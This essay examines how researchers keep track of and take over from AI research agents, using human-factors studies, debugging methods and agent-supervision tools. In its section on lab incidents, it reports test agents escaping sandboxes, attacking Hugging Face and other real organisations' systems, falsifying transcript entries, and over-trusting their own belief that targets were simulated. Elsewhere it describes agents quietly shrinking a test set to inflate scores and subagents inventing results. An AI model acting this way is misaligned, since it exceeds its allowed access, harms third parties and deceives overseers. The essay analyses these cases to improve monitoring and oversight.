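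On average, an interaction took 82 seconds, and a drone waited 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed help. Operators forgot drones that were circling over a target, or let others fly into dangerous areas. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) by 36% in the most automated version and by as much as 67% in the others. With only three people per version, the exact percentages mean little, but the unnoticed waits were probably the main problem because they were so much longer than the queues.

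To help users, one version of the software predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. The users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed attention. Kaber and Endsley had seen something similar in the students who lined up boxes in advance and lost track of the current game. A researcher who spends the afternoon planning tomorrow's experiments could likewise neglect today's.

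Cummings and Mitchell describe the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction, and even the limit is rough. The formula counts the time an agent spends queueing as a penalty because a waiting drone performs badly. A strict budget of the operator's time would leave those waits out, since she spends them working on another agent. The waits also depend on the number of agents, so a researcher can't measure them with three agents and assume they will be the same with seven. The original formula also leaves her no spare time. Seven agents that each need 5 minutes in every 35 would keep her constantly busy, but earlier studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance suffers when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, she would have 24.5 minutes in every 35, enough for just under five agents.

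More recent work also suggests that the older formulas overestimate how many agents one person can supervise. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a 2025 dissertation, attributes this partly to neglect time, which conflates what a robot can do with how its supervisor behaves. An agent may be able to work unaided for 30 minutes, but a researcher who trusts it may leave it for two hours.

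The formula also assumes that the robots are independent. Research agents often edit the same code and reuse each other's results, so a researcher who wants to understand one agent's change may first have to look at what the others did, which makes every interaction longer. A research agent that has finished can wait for instructions without doing harm, whereas a drone may be in danger while it waits. The more serious problem is a research agent that keeps working after it has gone wrong.

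In the invented example, an agent worked acceptably for about 300 minutes, from six in the evening until about eleven, when it removed the test documents. Suppose the researcher needs 10 minutes to fix this. If she noticed at once, the formula would allow 300/10 + 1 = 31 such agents. If she doesn't notice until nine the next morning, the ten-hour delay adds 600 minutes to the 10, and the formula gives 300/(10 + 600) + 1, or about 1.5.

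## Test agents whose actions laboratories discovered late

The ten-hour delay in that example is invented, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much longer ones. Agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems, and the companies found out between nine days and about seven months later.

Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability, which the companies run with a model's usual safeguards switched off, so they were more likely to attack something than an ordinary research agent would be. Nobody stopped them sooner for more familiar reasons. Staff were wrong about how a test was set up, had no suitable monitoring, or didn't read the logs. Nearly everything known about these mistakes comes from the companies.

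### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet and from other agents. But agents left each other messages on a server that the sandboxes shared, and some got onto the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, looking for ways to pass their tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

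| Date | What was happening | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages, and some had reached the internet | One team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Agents had gained control of the shared server the day before | An alert led on-call staff to the test and its message board, and they advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The agents' activity had put the server out of action | Staff discovered the break-in and began repairs, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board |
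| 8 July | Agents were on the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
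| 20 July | – | Staff connected their agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first but did not know who was behind it. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events and could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' logs but had not connected them with the attack. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack.

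OpenAI wrongly believed that the sandboxes kept the agents isolated. Some staff had evidence against this by late May. Yet the company restarted the tests on 7 July after blocking the routes it had found, and agents were online again within about a day. The test also contained tasks that may have had no solution. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI considers these unsolved tasks a significant reason why agents began looking for a way out. Researchers who knew that about a fifth of the tasks might be impossible would have had more reason to expect trouble.

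OpenAI already had systems that examined a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, for signs of misbehaviour. But it had used them mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research such as ExploitGym. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made this estimate after learning what the agents had done, so the monitoring might do less well against unfamiliar behaviour.

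Much of the evidence was in messages and transcripts that people had not read. The decision of 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the on-call staff had found the message board and knew which test it came from. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the important facts without foreseeing where they would lead. Eight days later, the leaders handling the server's failure did not even have those facts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI uses milder wording but accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

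Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Reading 70,000 items at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, and the investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts. They knew what they were looking for but could not read the whole record, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

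METR did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so the account of what staff knew on each date relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, for example by making one command look like another. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but a researcher would need to know which kind she was reading.

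### Anthropic and the tests that were online

On 21 July, OpenAI announced its agents' part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for something similar. A company called Irregular had built some of these tests, in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Both companies believed this, but the machines were online because the companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains.

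Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. In each, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the agents' behaviour.

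| When | What Anthropic believed | What it later found |
|---|---|---|
| January to 23 July | The test machines were offline | Some were online, and Claude had broken into real systems |
| 30 July | There were three incidents, the earliest in April | A fourth dated from January |
| 30 July | Claude attacked real systems mainly because it took them for part of the simulation | Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it |

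Someone could have tested the wrong belief about configuration by trying to open an outside website from one of the machines. Anthropic agrees that checking the connections before the tests would have helped, as would monitoring the logs in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

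Reviewing a random sample of the runs would probably have missed these incidents. The three that Anthropic first found involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or one in 23,501. If a reviewer examines a random fraction *s* of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶, which is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. The reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Checking one machine's connection would have taken far less work and been more reliable, if someone had thought to question it.

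Reading the transcripts, which nobody had done, would have shown staff that the machine was online. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, and in all four the model eventually identified the company's system as real in its written reasoning.

Anthropic emphasises that it found the incidents through its own review. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that the review began only after OpenAI's announcement and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. The objection seems fair for these tests. Anthropic had the transcripts and could search them, but OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. It found the three incidents within a day of starting.

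Anthropic's change of explanation also shows that staff can find the right transcripts and still misjudge what they mean. In July, Anthropic relied on Claude's written statements that the systems were simulated. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that those statements alone did not justify such strong claims.

### OpenAI and the Medicare files

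On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and read files that were not public. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the episode on 11 August while reviewing past agent activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. They show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the episode by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September.

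Australian ministers complained of an 84-day delay. OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the agency, so only the first 54 days are evidence of late discovery. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the later gap to checking the facts.

News reports do not describe a wrong setting like the one in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI wanted this agent to look for information online, so any mistaken belief was probably about what the agent would do when a website refused a request. Monitoring may have been missing for the same reason as in the Hugging Face case, since this was also a research test and OpenAI mainly monitored coding. The data must have existed all along, because the August review found the June events in old records.

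Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia had not noticed the agent either, and that the government's investigation will cover why. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 35 hours later during their daily check. They confirmed the weakness four days later and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until 19 September. As with OpenAI's alert of 27 June, people had the information for some time before they decided how much it mattered.

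### What the companies changed

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The new rule would require staff to have a reason to continue a test, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff let one continue because they saw no need to stop it.

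OpenAI is also building a way to stop every test of a given type at once, and is defining who must hear about an incident and who may halt the work. The leaders did not know about the message board, and these changes address that more directly than extra monitoring would. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI says it will publish a first notice as soon as possible.

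Anthropic paused many of its tests and some of its training while it added safeguards. A new monitor watches for agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to confirm that each task has a solution, and to state what is off limits. It recommends telling an agent "You should not access the internet" rather than that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong.

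Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents. The real-time monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the ones that review a model's chain of thought afterwards missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and these monitors treated this as true. An automatic reviewer can therefore make the same mistake as a person who relies on an agent's summary. Tests on known incidents also can't show how well the monitors will detect new ones.

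Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer. It is now making such warnings harder to dismiss. METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

### From a company's delay to one researcher's awareness

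These delays do not directly measure how well any researcher kept track of her agents. A company's delay ends when someone who can act recognises the problem, and individual employees may know much more or much less before then. In the Hugging Face case, one team had seen messages and forbidden internet access almost eight weeks before OpenAI stopped the tests, so that delay is better evidence of how an organisation judges warnings and passes them on.

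Anthropic's case is stronger evidence about individuals. If neither company knew that the machines were online, everyone who ran those tests was wrong about an important setting. But they made that mistake before any agent started work, and could have made it just as easily when setting up tests for humans. To attribute the delay to people being out of the loop, one would need to know whether a person doing the task by hand would have noticed sooner.

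In one incident, the agent needed an account on a real website, so it looked for a phone number, and then for money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test. This is plausible, and it is the closest any of the cases comes to comparing supervising the work with doing it. But it is Anthropic's opinion after the event, and nobody has tested it.

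The cases are also unrepresentative. They became public because agents reached other organisations, and problems that staff catch in an hour seldom make the news, so we can't calculate from these cases how often researchers lose track of agents. The scale was unusual too. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. A researcher with a single agent has far less to read, but she has no on-call staff and probably no security alerts.

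Still, the same three failures can occur in a small project, and all three occur in the invented example of the night of 64 commits. The real cases make this example more believable, because specialists with security teams made similar mistakes about tests they knew could be dangerous.

Staff did not truly take over in any of these cases, because they stopped the agents instead of finishing the agents' tasks by hand. The repair of OpenAI's server in early July came closest. Like the crew near Cali, staff corrected only the problem they could see. They removed the access they had discovered and restarted the tests, while their leaders did not know that agents had been sharing what they learned.

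## Stepping back in when something breaks

When something breaks, a researcher who wants to keep using her project has to stop her agents and also find out what went wrong and which results it affected. Taking over involves six steps: noticing the fault, stopping the runs that depend on it, establishing the project's current state, reconstructing what changed and why, locating the cause, and either reverting the change, repairing it or delegating the work again. Each step requires knowledge that she would probably have had if she had done the work herself.

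No published study seems to have followed a researcher through all six steps. The evidence comes from psychology experiments with puzzles, recordings of programmers, interviews with researchers who use agents, and a test in which agents did research almost alone.

### Noticing the fault and stopping the runs

In the invented example of the night with 64 commits, an agent removed 300 long documents from the test set, and the morning summary gave a misleading accuracy of 78%. Suppose the researcher discovers the problem by luck. At ten o'clock she reruns the old model to make a chart, and it scores 80% instead of the 71% in the table. The old model is the same, so the evaluation must have changed.

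For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers in machine learning, neuroscience and related fields who used coding agents daily or almost daily. Three described mistakes they had found in agents' work. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that one wrong if-statement had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the subject well enough to find the result suspicious. The third had confirmed that the agent followed the plan, but later found a mistake in the code that affected the result.

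A summary can easily hide a fault like the wrong sample size. If a model gets each question right 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 1 point with 2,000 questions and about 10 points with 20. A summary could report either result as a percentage, but the smaller experiment can't distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. The interviews can't show how many such faults people never noticed.

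Once the researcher knows something is wrong, she should stop the affected runs. If she doesn't know which runs those are, she can stop everything, including good runs, or let everything continue and waste computing time on bad ones. Stopping everything is usually better if the runs save checkpoints, because she can resume the good ones later. It also keeps the project from changing while she investigates. At the night's rate, the agents would otherwise make about 13 more commits in three hours.

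She also needs to know whether the fault is in the training or the evaluation. If the 40 runs were spread evenly over the night, about 27 of them finished after the agent changed the test. Their scores are misleading, but the models may be fine. Scoring them again at 5 minutes each would take two and a quarter hours. If the agent had damaged the training data instead, she would have to retrain all 27, which would take 54 hours of computing at two hours each.

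### Remembering where the project stood

To establish the current state of the project, the researcher starts from what she remembers of the evening before. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed a mathematical model of how people remember what they were about to do. Each goal has an activation, which determines how easily it comes to mind:

*m* = ln(*n*/√*T*),

where *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and *T* is the number of seconds since they formed it.

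Suppose the researcher decides at five in the afternoon to check how the model handles long documents, and thinks of this 60 times before she leaves at six. The goal's activation is then ln(60/60) = 0. If she doesn't think of it again until nine the next morning, *T* grows to 57,600 seconds and the activation falls to ln(60/240), or about −1.4. In Altmann and Trafton's simulation, a person can't recall a goal with an activation below 0 without a reminder. They tested their memory model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and set a new goal about every seven seconds, so the figure for a whole night is only an illustration.

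Newer goals also compete with older ones, so even a fairly strong memory may need a reminder. According to the model, a reminder works only if the person thought of it together with the goal before stopping and notices it again on returning. A half-finished function on the researcher's screen could remind her what she meant to do next, but an agent may have rewritten it overnight.

Later experiments support parts of this account. In Altmann and Trafton's *Task Interruption*, people took 3.8 seconds to resume a task after an interruption, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis's *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* found that people took longer to resume after longer interruptions (up to a minute) and after more demanding ones. Hodgetts and Jones's *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* is the most relevant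 to agents. People solving a puzzle resumed it faster if they'd had a moment to prepare for the interruption, but more slowly if the experimenters had changed the visual cues in the meantime, much as agents change a researcher's cues when they edit her project while she is away.

The delays in such experiments are small, but programmers can take much longer to resume work. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed recordings from 2005 of 85 programmers doing their ordinary work. They counted a new session whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes without activity, which gave almost 10,000 sessions. Among the sessions that included editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10%, and took more than half an hour to make it in about 30%.

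For 12 of the programmers, the recordings also showed in detail where they had looked. They made their first edit without visiting another part of the code in only 7.5% of sessions. They typically looked at between 2 and 12 places first, with an average of 7. When they went back to the function they had last edited, they started within a minute in 35% of cases, but they went back to it in only 17% of sessions.

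Parnin and Rugaber treat these delays as upper limits on the time people need to resume a task, because a programmer who hasn't typed for half an hour may be planning something new or tracking down a bug. The recordings also covered only the code editor, so they missed things such as notes on paper. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes to resume work.

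A researcher who returns to a project after agents have changed the code needs the version history to see what is different. Her notes describe the project as she left it, and the code shows only its current state. Reading notes and looking around the code are sensible ways to resume work when a program has barely changed. In Parnin and Rugaber's recordings, programmers consulted the version history before their first edit in only 4% of sessions, so she may have to change how she usually resumes work.

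### Reconstructing what the agents did and why

Suh and colleagues' interviews give the best available estimate of how long researchers spend catching up with agents. A run here is everything an agent does on one assignment, which may include many experiments. The runs lasted from 5 minutes to more than 19 hours. People said they spent between 30 minutes and 3 hours making sense of a run, though three of them said only that it took at least two hours.

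The time people needed to understand a run did not grow in proportion to its length. The person with the shortest runs, of 5 to 30 minutes, needed 30 minutes to an hour, longer than the agent had worked. Someone whose runs took from 5 to more than 19 hours needed at least two hours. People probably skip more of a long run. In a later survey of 14 other researchers, 13 said they skimmed an agent's outputs and concentrated on what looked important, and only two said they read everything in order.

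All 12 interviewees found it hard to reconstruct what an agent had decided and why. One had watched an agent discard promising hypotheses without visible reasoning. Another described "forks in the road" where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one without saying so. Written plans did not solve this, because the agent still had to decide which hypotheses to pursue first and how to resolve ambiguities. Interviewees also struggled to see which findings supported or contradicted each other. One neuroscientist built a table by hand to compare the verdicts on hypotheses across brain areas and task stages.

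These difficulties affected what people would delegate. Interviewees said they delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions were useful, and less when they couldn't. One became reluctant to delegate long tasks after running into trouble from decisions he hadn't seen.

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a program that displays an agent's work as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, along with the reasons it recorded for ruling any out. Users can also arrange the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including as a table, a timeline and a graph that links each hypothesis to the experiments that tested it.

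To test Atlas, Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers for two research goals each, and had an agent work on each goal for an average of 84 minutes. A run produced or collected about 170 papers, experiments and other items. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other with an ordinary chat window and file viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. The order varied between researchers.

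The researchers rated their understanding of the agent's decisions higher with Atlas (median 6.0) than with the ordinary display (3.8). They also reported less workload (8.8 compared with 12.0 on a scale from 0 to 20). All 14 preferred Atlas for seeing what the agent had decided and why, although three found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary display. A complete log doesn't guarantee that people will find what they need. The ordinary display's log contained the same abandoned directions, but people often failed to find them.

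It is unclear whether Atlas would help someone take over from an agent when something breaks. Suh and colleagues measured how well people thought they understood the runs but did not check whether they were right. They acknowledge that the ratings don't show whether people verify an agent's work more accurately. They also didn't plant a fault, such as a wrong sample size, to see who would find it. The recorded reasons came from the agent, so they could be wrong in the same way as its summaries.

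A more encouraging example came from a small trial in which six of the researchers used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had concluded from the agent's summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset. But two people who looked for the reasoning behind an agent's choices found only the sequence of steps, so Atlas may be better at showing what an agent did than why.

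### Searching 64 commits for the cause

The researcher in the example can find the commit that changed the test without understanding everything the agents did that night. She can use a binary search, which the version-control program Git partly automates with its "bisect" command. She needs one version of the code from before the fault, one from after it, and a check that distinguishes them. She then checks the version in the middle and discards the half of the history that can't contain the cause.

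Her test is to score the old model, which gets 71% on the full set of documents and 80% on the shortened one. If commit 23 is to blame, the search goes like this:

| Test | Commit tested | Old model's score | Commits that could be to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80% | 1 to 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 71% | 17 to 32 |
| 3 | 24 | 80% | 17 to 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 71% | 21 to 24 |
| 5 | 22 | 71% | 23 and 24 |
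| 6 | 23 | 80% | 23 |

The search takes six tests because 64 = 2⁶. At 5 minutes each, they take 30 minutes, while reading the night's work would take more than four and a half hours. Searching *k* commits takes log₂ *k* tests, rounded up, so if the agents made twice as many commits, she would need only one more test, while reading everything would take twice as long.

If the fault were in the training code, she would have to train a model for each test, and six tests at two hours each would take 12 hours. With enough computers to run three tests at a time, she could divide the remaining commits into quarters instead of halves and finish in three rounds, or 6 hours.

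Training also involves chance, because a different random seed can give a somewhat better or worse model. If each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Running each test three times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 96%, but would take 36 hours on one computer.

She will only search if the 80% strikes her as odd, and how long the search takes depends heavily on what she already knows. If she knows that only four of the 64 commits touched the evaluation script, she can find the cause with two tests or by reading the four. If she doesn't realise that the evaluation has changed, she may train a new model at each commit she tests, and spend 12 hours finding an answer she could have had in 30 minutes.

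### When changes interact

A binary search is reliable only if a single commit caused the fault and every later version has it. This can fail when changes affect each other. Suppose commit 10 raises the learning rate and commit 50 removes warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate is kept low. Each change is harmless alone, but together they make training unstable. Every version before commit 50 passes the test, so the search identifies commit 50 as the cause. Reverting that commit makes training work again, but the high learning rate remains and may cause trouble when combined with a later change.

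A later commit can also hide a fault. Suppose commit 12 puts duplicate documents into the training data, commit 30 happens to remove them, and commit 45 undoes that removal. Version 32 passes the test, so the search rules out every commit up to that point, including commit 12. It ends at commit 45, which only brought the duplicates back.

Some faults have no single cause. If ten commits each reduce accuracy by 0.3 points, the model loses 3 points. But with 1,000 test documents and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so one test can't reliably detect the effect of any single commit. A search for the faulty commit will still end at one of them, but chance will largely determine which. If other changes improve accuracy by 3 points, the final score will be the same as before, and the researcher may never suspect a fault.

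Testing combinations directly is rarely practical. At two hours each, the 2,016 possible pairs of commits would take 4,032 hours to test, or 24 weeks on one computer. To choose which pairs to test, she needs to know what the changes do. Someone who understands how models learn would immediately connect the learning rate with the start of training. A binary search can save her from reading harmless commits, but she still needs that kind of knowledge when changes interact.

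### Reverting, repairing or delegating again

Once the researcher has found commit 23, she could revert it, but the memory error that the agent avoided would return. If she doesn't know this, the evaluation may crash again the next night and another agent may solve the problem the same way. A better repair would keep all 1,000 documents and process the long ones in smaller pieces.

She then scores the new model on the full set. Suppose it gets 144 of the 300 long documents right. With the 546 it got right among the others, that makes 690 out of 1,000, or 69%. The apparent 7-point gain is now a 2-point loss, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

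After the test works again, she still has to check any later commits that agents kept because of misleading scores. A participant in Suh and colleagues' study made a related point about redirecting an agent: "I need to know what point to steer".

If she delegates the repair, she has to tell the agent what counts as a repair. "Fix the memory error" isn't enough, because an agent had already done that without scoring all 1,000 documents. Adding "and score all 1,000 documents" rules out that mistake, but she can add it only because she now understands what went wrong.

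### Whether the researcher has to be able to take over

Taking over a research project is easier in several ways than taking over an aircraft. A researcher has time to investigate and can restore yesterday's code, run it beside today's, and repeat an experiment under different conditions.

In other ways her position is worse than a pilot's. Cockpit instruments show a pilot immediately whether a correction has worked, but she may have to wait two hours for a training run to find out. Restoring the code also won't undo everything, because she may already have sent a colleague the 78% or used it to choose her next month's experiments.

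Arguably, she still doesn't need to be able to take over. If a night's work looks wrong, she can discard it and start again from the last version she trusts. If one night in ten goes wrong, she would lose a tenth of the agents' work, whereas keeping up with everything would take her more than four hours of reading a day. She could also ask an agent to investigate. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, even students who understood their code poorly could extend it about as well as the others after losing their agent, though they didn't have to find out why something had gone wrong.

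Agents can already diagnose many faults. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors from both papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the expected data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. It ran in OpenClaw, a program that lets different companies' models work as agents.

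The agents did the engineering the research required and resolved every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw, which Kirgis and colleagues had to repair themselves. Most of the colleagues they surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented computers kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found and fixed the problem. When a new experiment seemed to reverse one paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The lead agents also caught five cases in which subordinate agents had invented or misrepresented results.

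The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. In the study of data for tables, the agent tried six approaches in the first fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided that all six had failed and argued that no such method could work. The author who reviewed the paper called this conclusion "a huge leap".

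Another agent regularly reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms included many that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, because they didn't recognise which criticisms were serious enough to require a new approach. However, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

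The evidence covers only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design or interpretation. The team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

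Nobody asked the human authors to take over the agents' code, either, so the experiment can't show whether they could have rescued the projects or would have done better to start again. But it does show that agents can be good at getting experiments to run but poor at judging whether the experiments answer the question. The agent that skipped the long documents to save memory made the same sort of mistake.

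Asking an agent to diagnose a fault also works best when the researcher knows what to ask. An agent could probably find commit 23 in minutes if she asks why the old model now scores 80%. But if she asks whether last night's results look sound, it may repeat that all 40 runs finished and accuracy rose by 7 points. Suh and colleagues similarly argue that follow-up questions are useful when people know what they want to find, but that reviewing a run also involves discovering what deserves attention.

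The case for researchers being able to take over all the work by hand is therefore fairly weak. An agent can search the commits, repair a script and rerun an evaluation, and the researcher can discard a night's work if it isn't worth saving. It is harder to do without someone who can recognise an implausible result, choose a test that would expose the fault, and decide whether the problem lies in the code or the whole approach.

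That ability may depend on having done the work. The researchers who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, which is why Kirgis and colleagues chose them. The researcher who caught the wrong if-statement was an expert in the field. They all learned at least part of what they knew by doing research themselves. No experiment has tested whether someone who had only supervised agents could judge the results as well.

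## Methods for keeping track, and what tests of them show

If people learn to judge research partly by doing it, a researcher who delegates to agents needs other ways to maintain her understanding. People have proposed four main kinds of method, each meant to preserve something different.

| Method | What it is meant to preserve | On the invented night of 64 commits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Her part in the choices that matter most | An agent has to ask before it removes 300 test documents |
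| Written records | The reasons for each step, including the failures | She can read why the documents are gone |
| Views of the work | Her picture of how the project fits together | A diagram marks the evaluation as changed |
| Keeping a hand in | The understanding that comes from doing the work | She wrote the evaluation script, so she knows what it should count |

Testing whether a method keeps people aware of a project requires asking them about it and checking their answers, and testing whether it helps them recover requires making them take over the work. Timing people or asking whether they like a tool is easier, so that kind of evidence is more common.

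### Decision points

A check-in lets the researcher see a change before the agent builds on it. It also keeps her involved in some decisions, as do the intermediate levels of automation that Endsley and Kiris favoured. Deciding when the agent should stop to check in is the hard part.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 programmers who used coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 feared losing their understanding of the codebase. Eleven wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. It also cites an experiment in which 81% of 48 people preferred intermediate checkpoints to confirming everything at the end. These are all preferences, like the wishes for check-ins in Wu and colleagues' larger survey.

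Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to stop and ask. It describes each action it proposes with 13 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₃, such as the size of the diff, how much of the code it could affect, and how often the developer has refused similar changes. It gives each number a weight and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃)).

In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, Hedwig goes ahead silently if the score is above 0.90. If the score is between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead but lists the action for the developer to inspect later. Below 0.20, it stops and asks the developer. It adjusts the weights after each of the developer's decisions, so it asks less often about kinds of change they keep approving. Developers can also set fixed rules, such as a ban on editing a certain folder, which apply regardless of the score.

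Shukla and colleagues have tested Hedwig only on invented developers. The agent made 11 edits to a small program, and a language model acting as judge marked four that a cautious developer would want to approve. Hedwig asked about six edits, including all four. Claude Code, which had the cautious developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four and missed the other two, although the instructions explicitly covered them. For an invented developer who preferred few interruptions, the judge marked no edits as needing a check-in, but Hedwig still asked four times.

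Each system did the test only once with each developer's preferences, and Hedwig had already trained on examples of that developer's decisions. At best, the result suggests that Hedwig can ask questions at roughly the right moments. It can't show whether a person who answers them ends up knowing more about the project.

Learning from approvals could make the problem worse. If a researcher often approves actions without close review, as many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey did, Hedwig may learn to stop showing her those actions. Hedwig also records how carefully she reviews changes, which might limit the effect. But it treats changes to tests and documentation as low risk, and it could easily mistake a small edit to an evaluation script for one of these. A fixed rule that agents must ask before changing the evaluation would be safer than a learned score.

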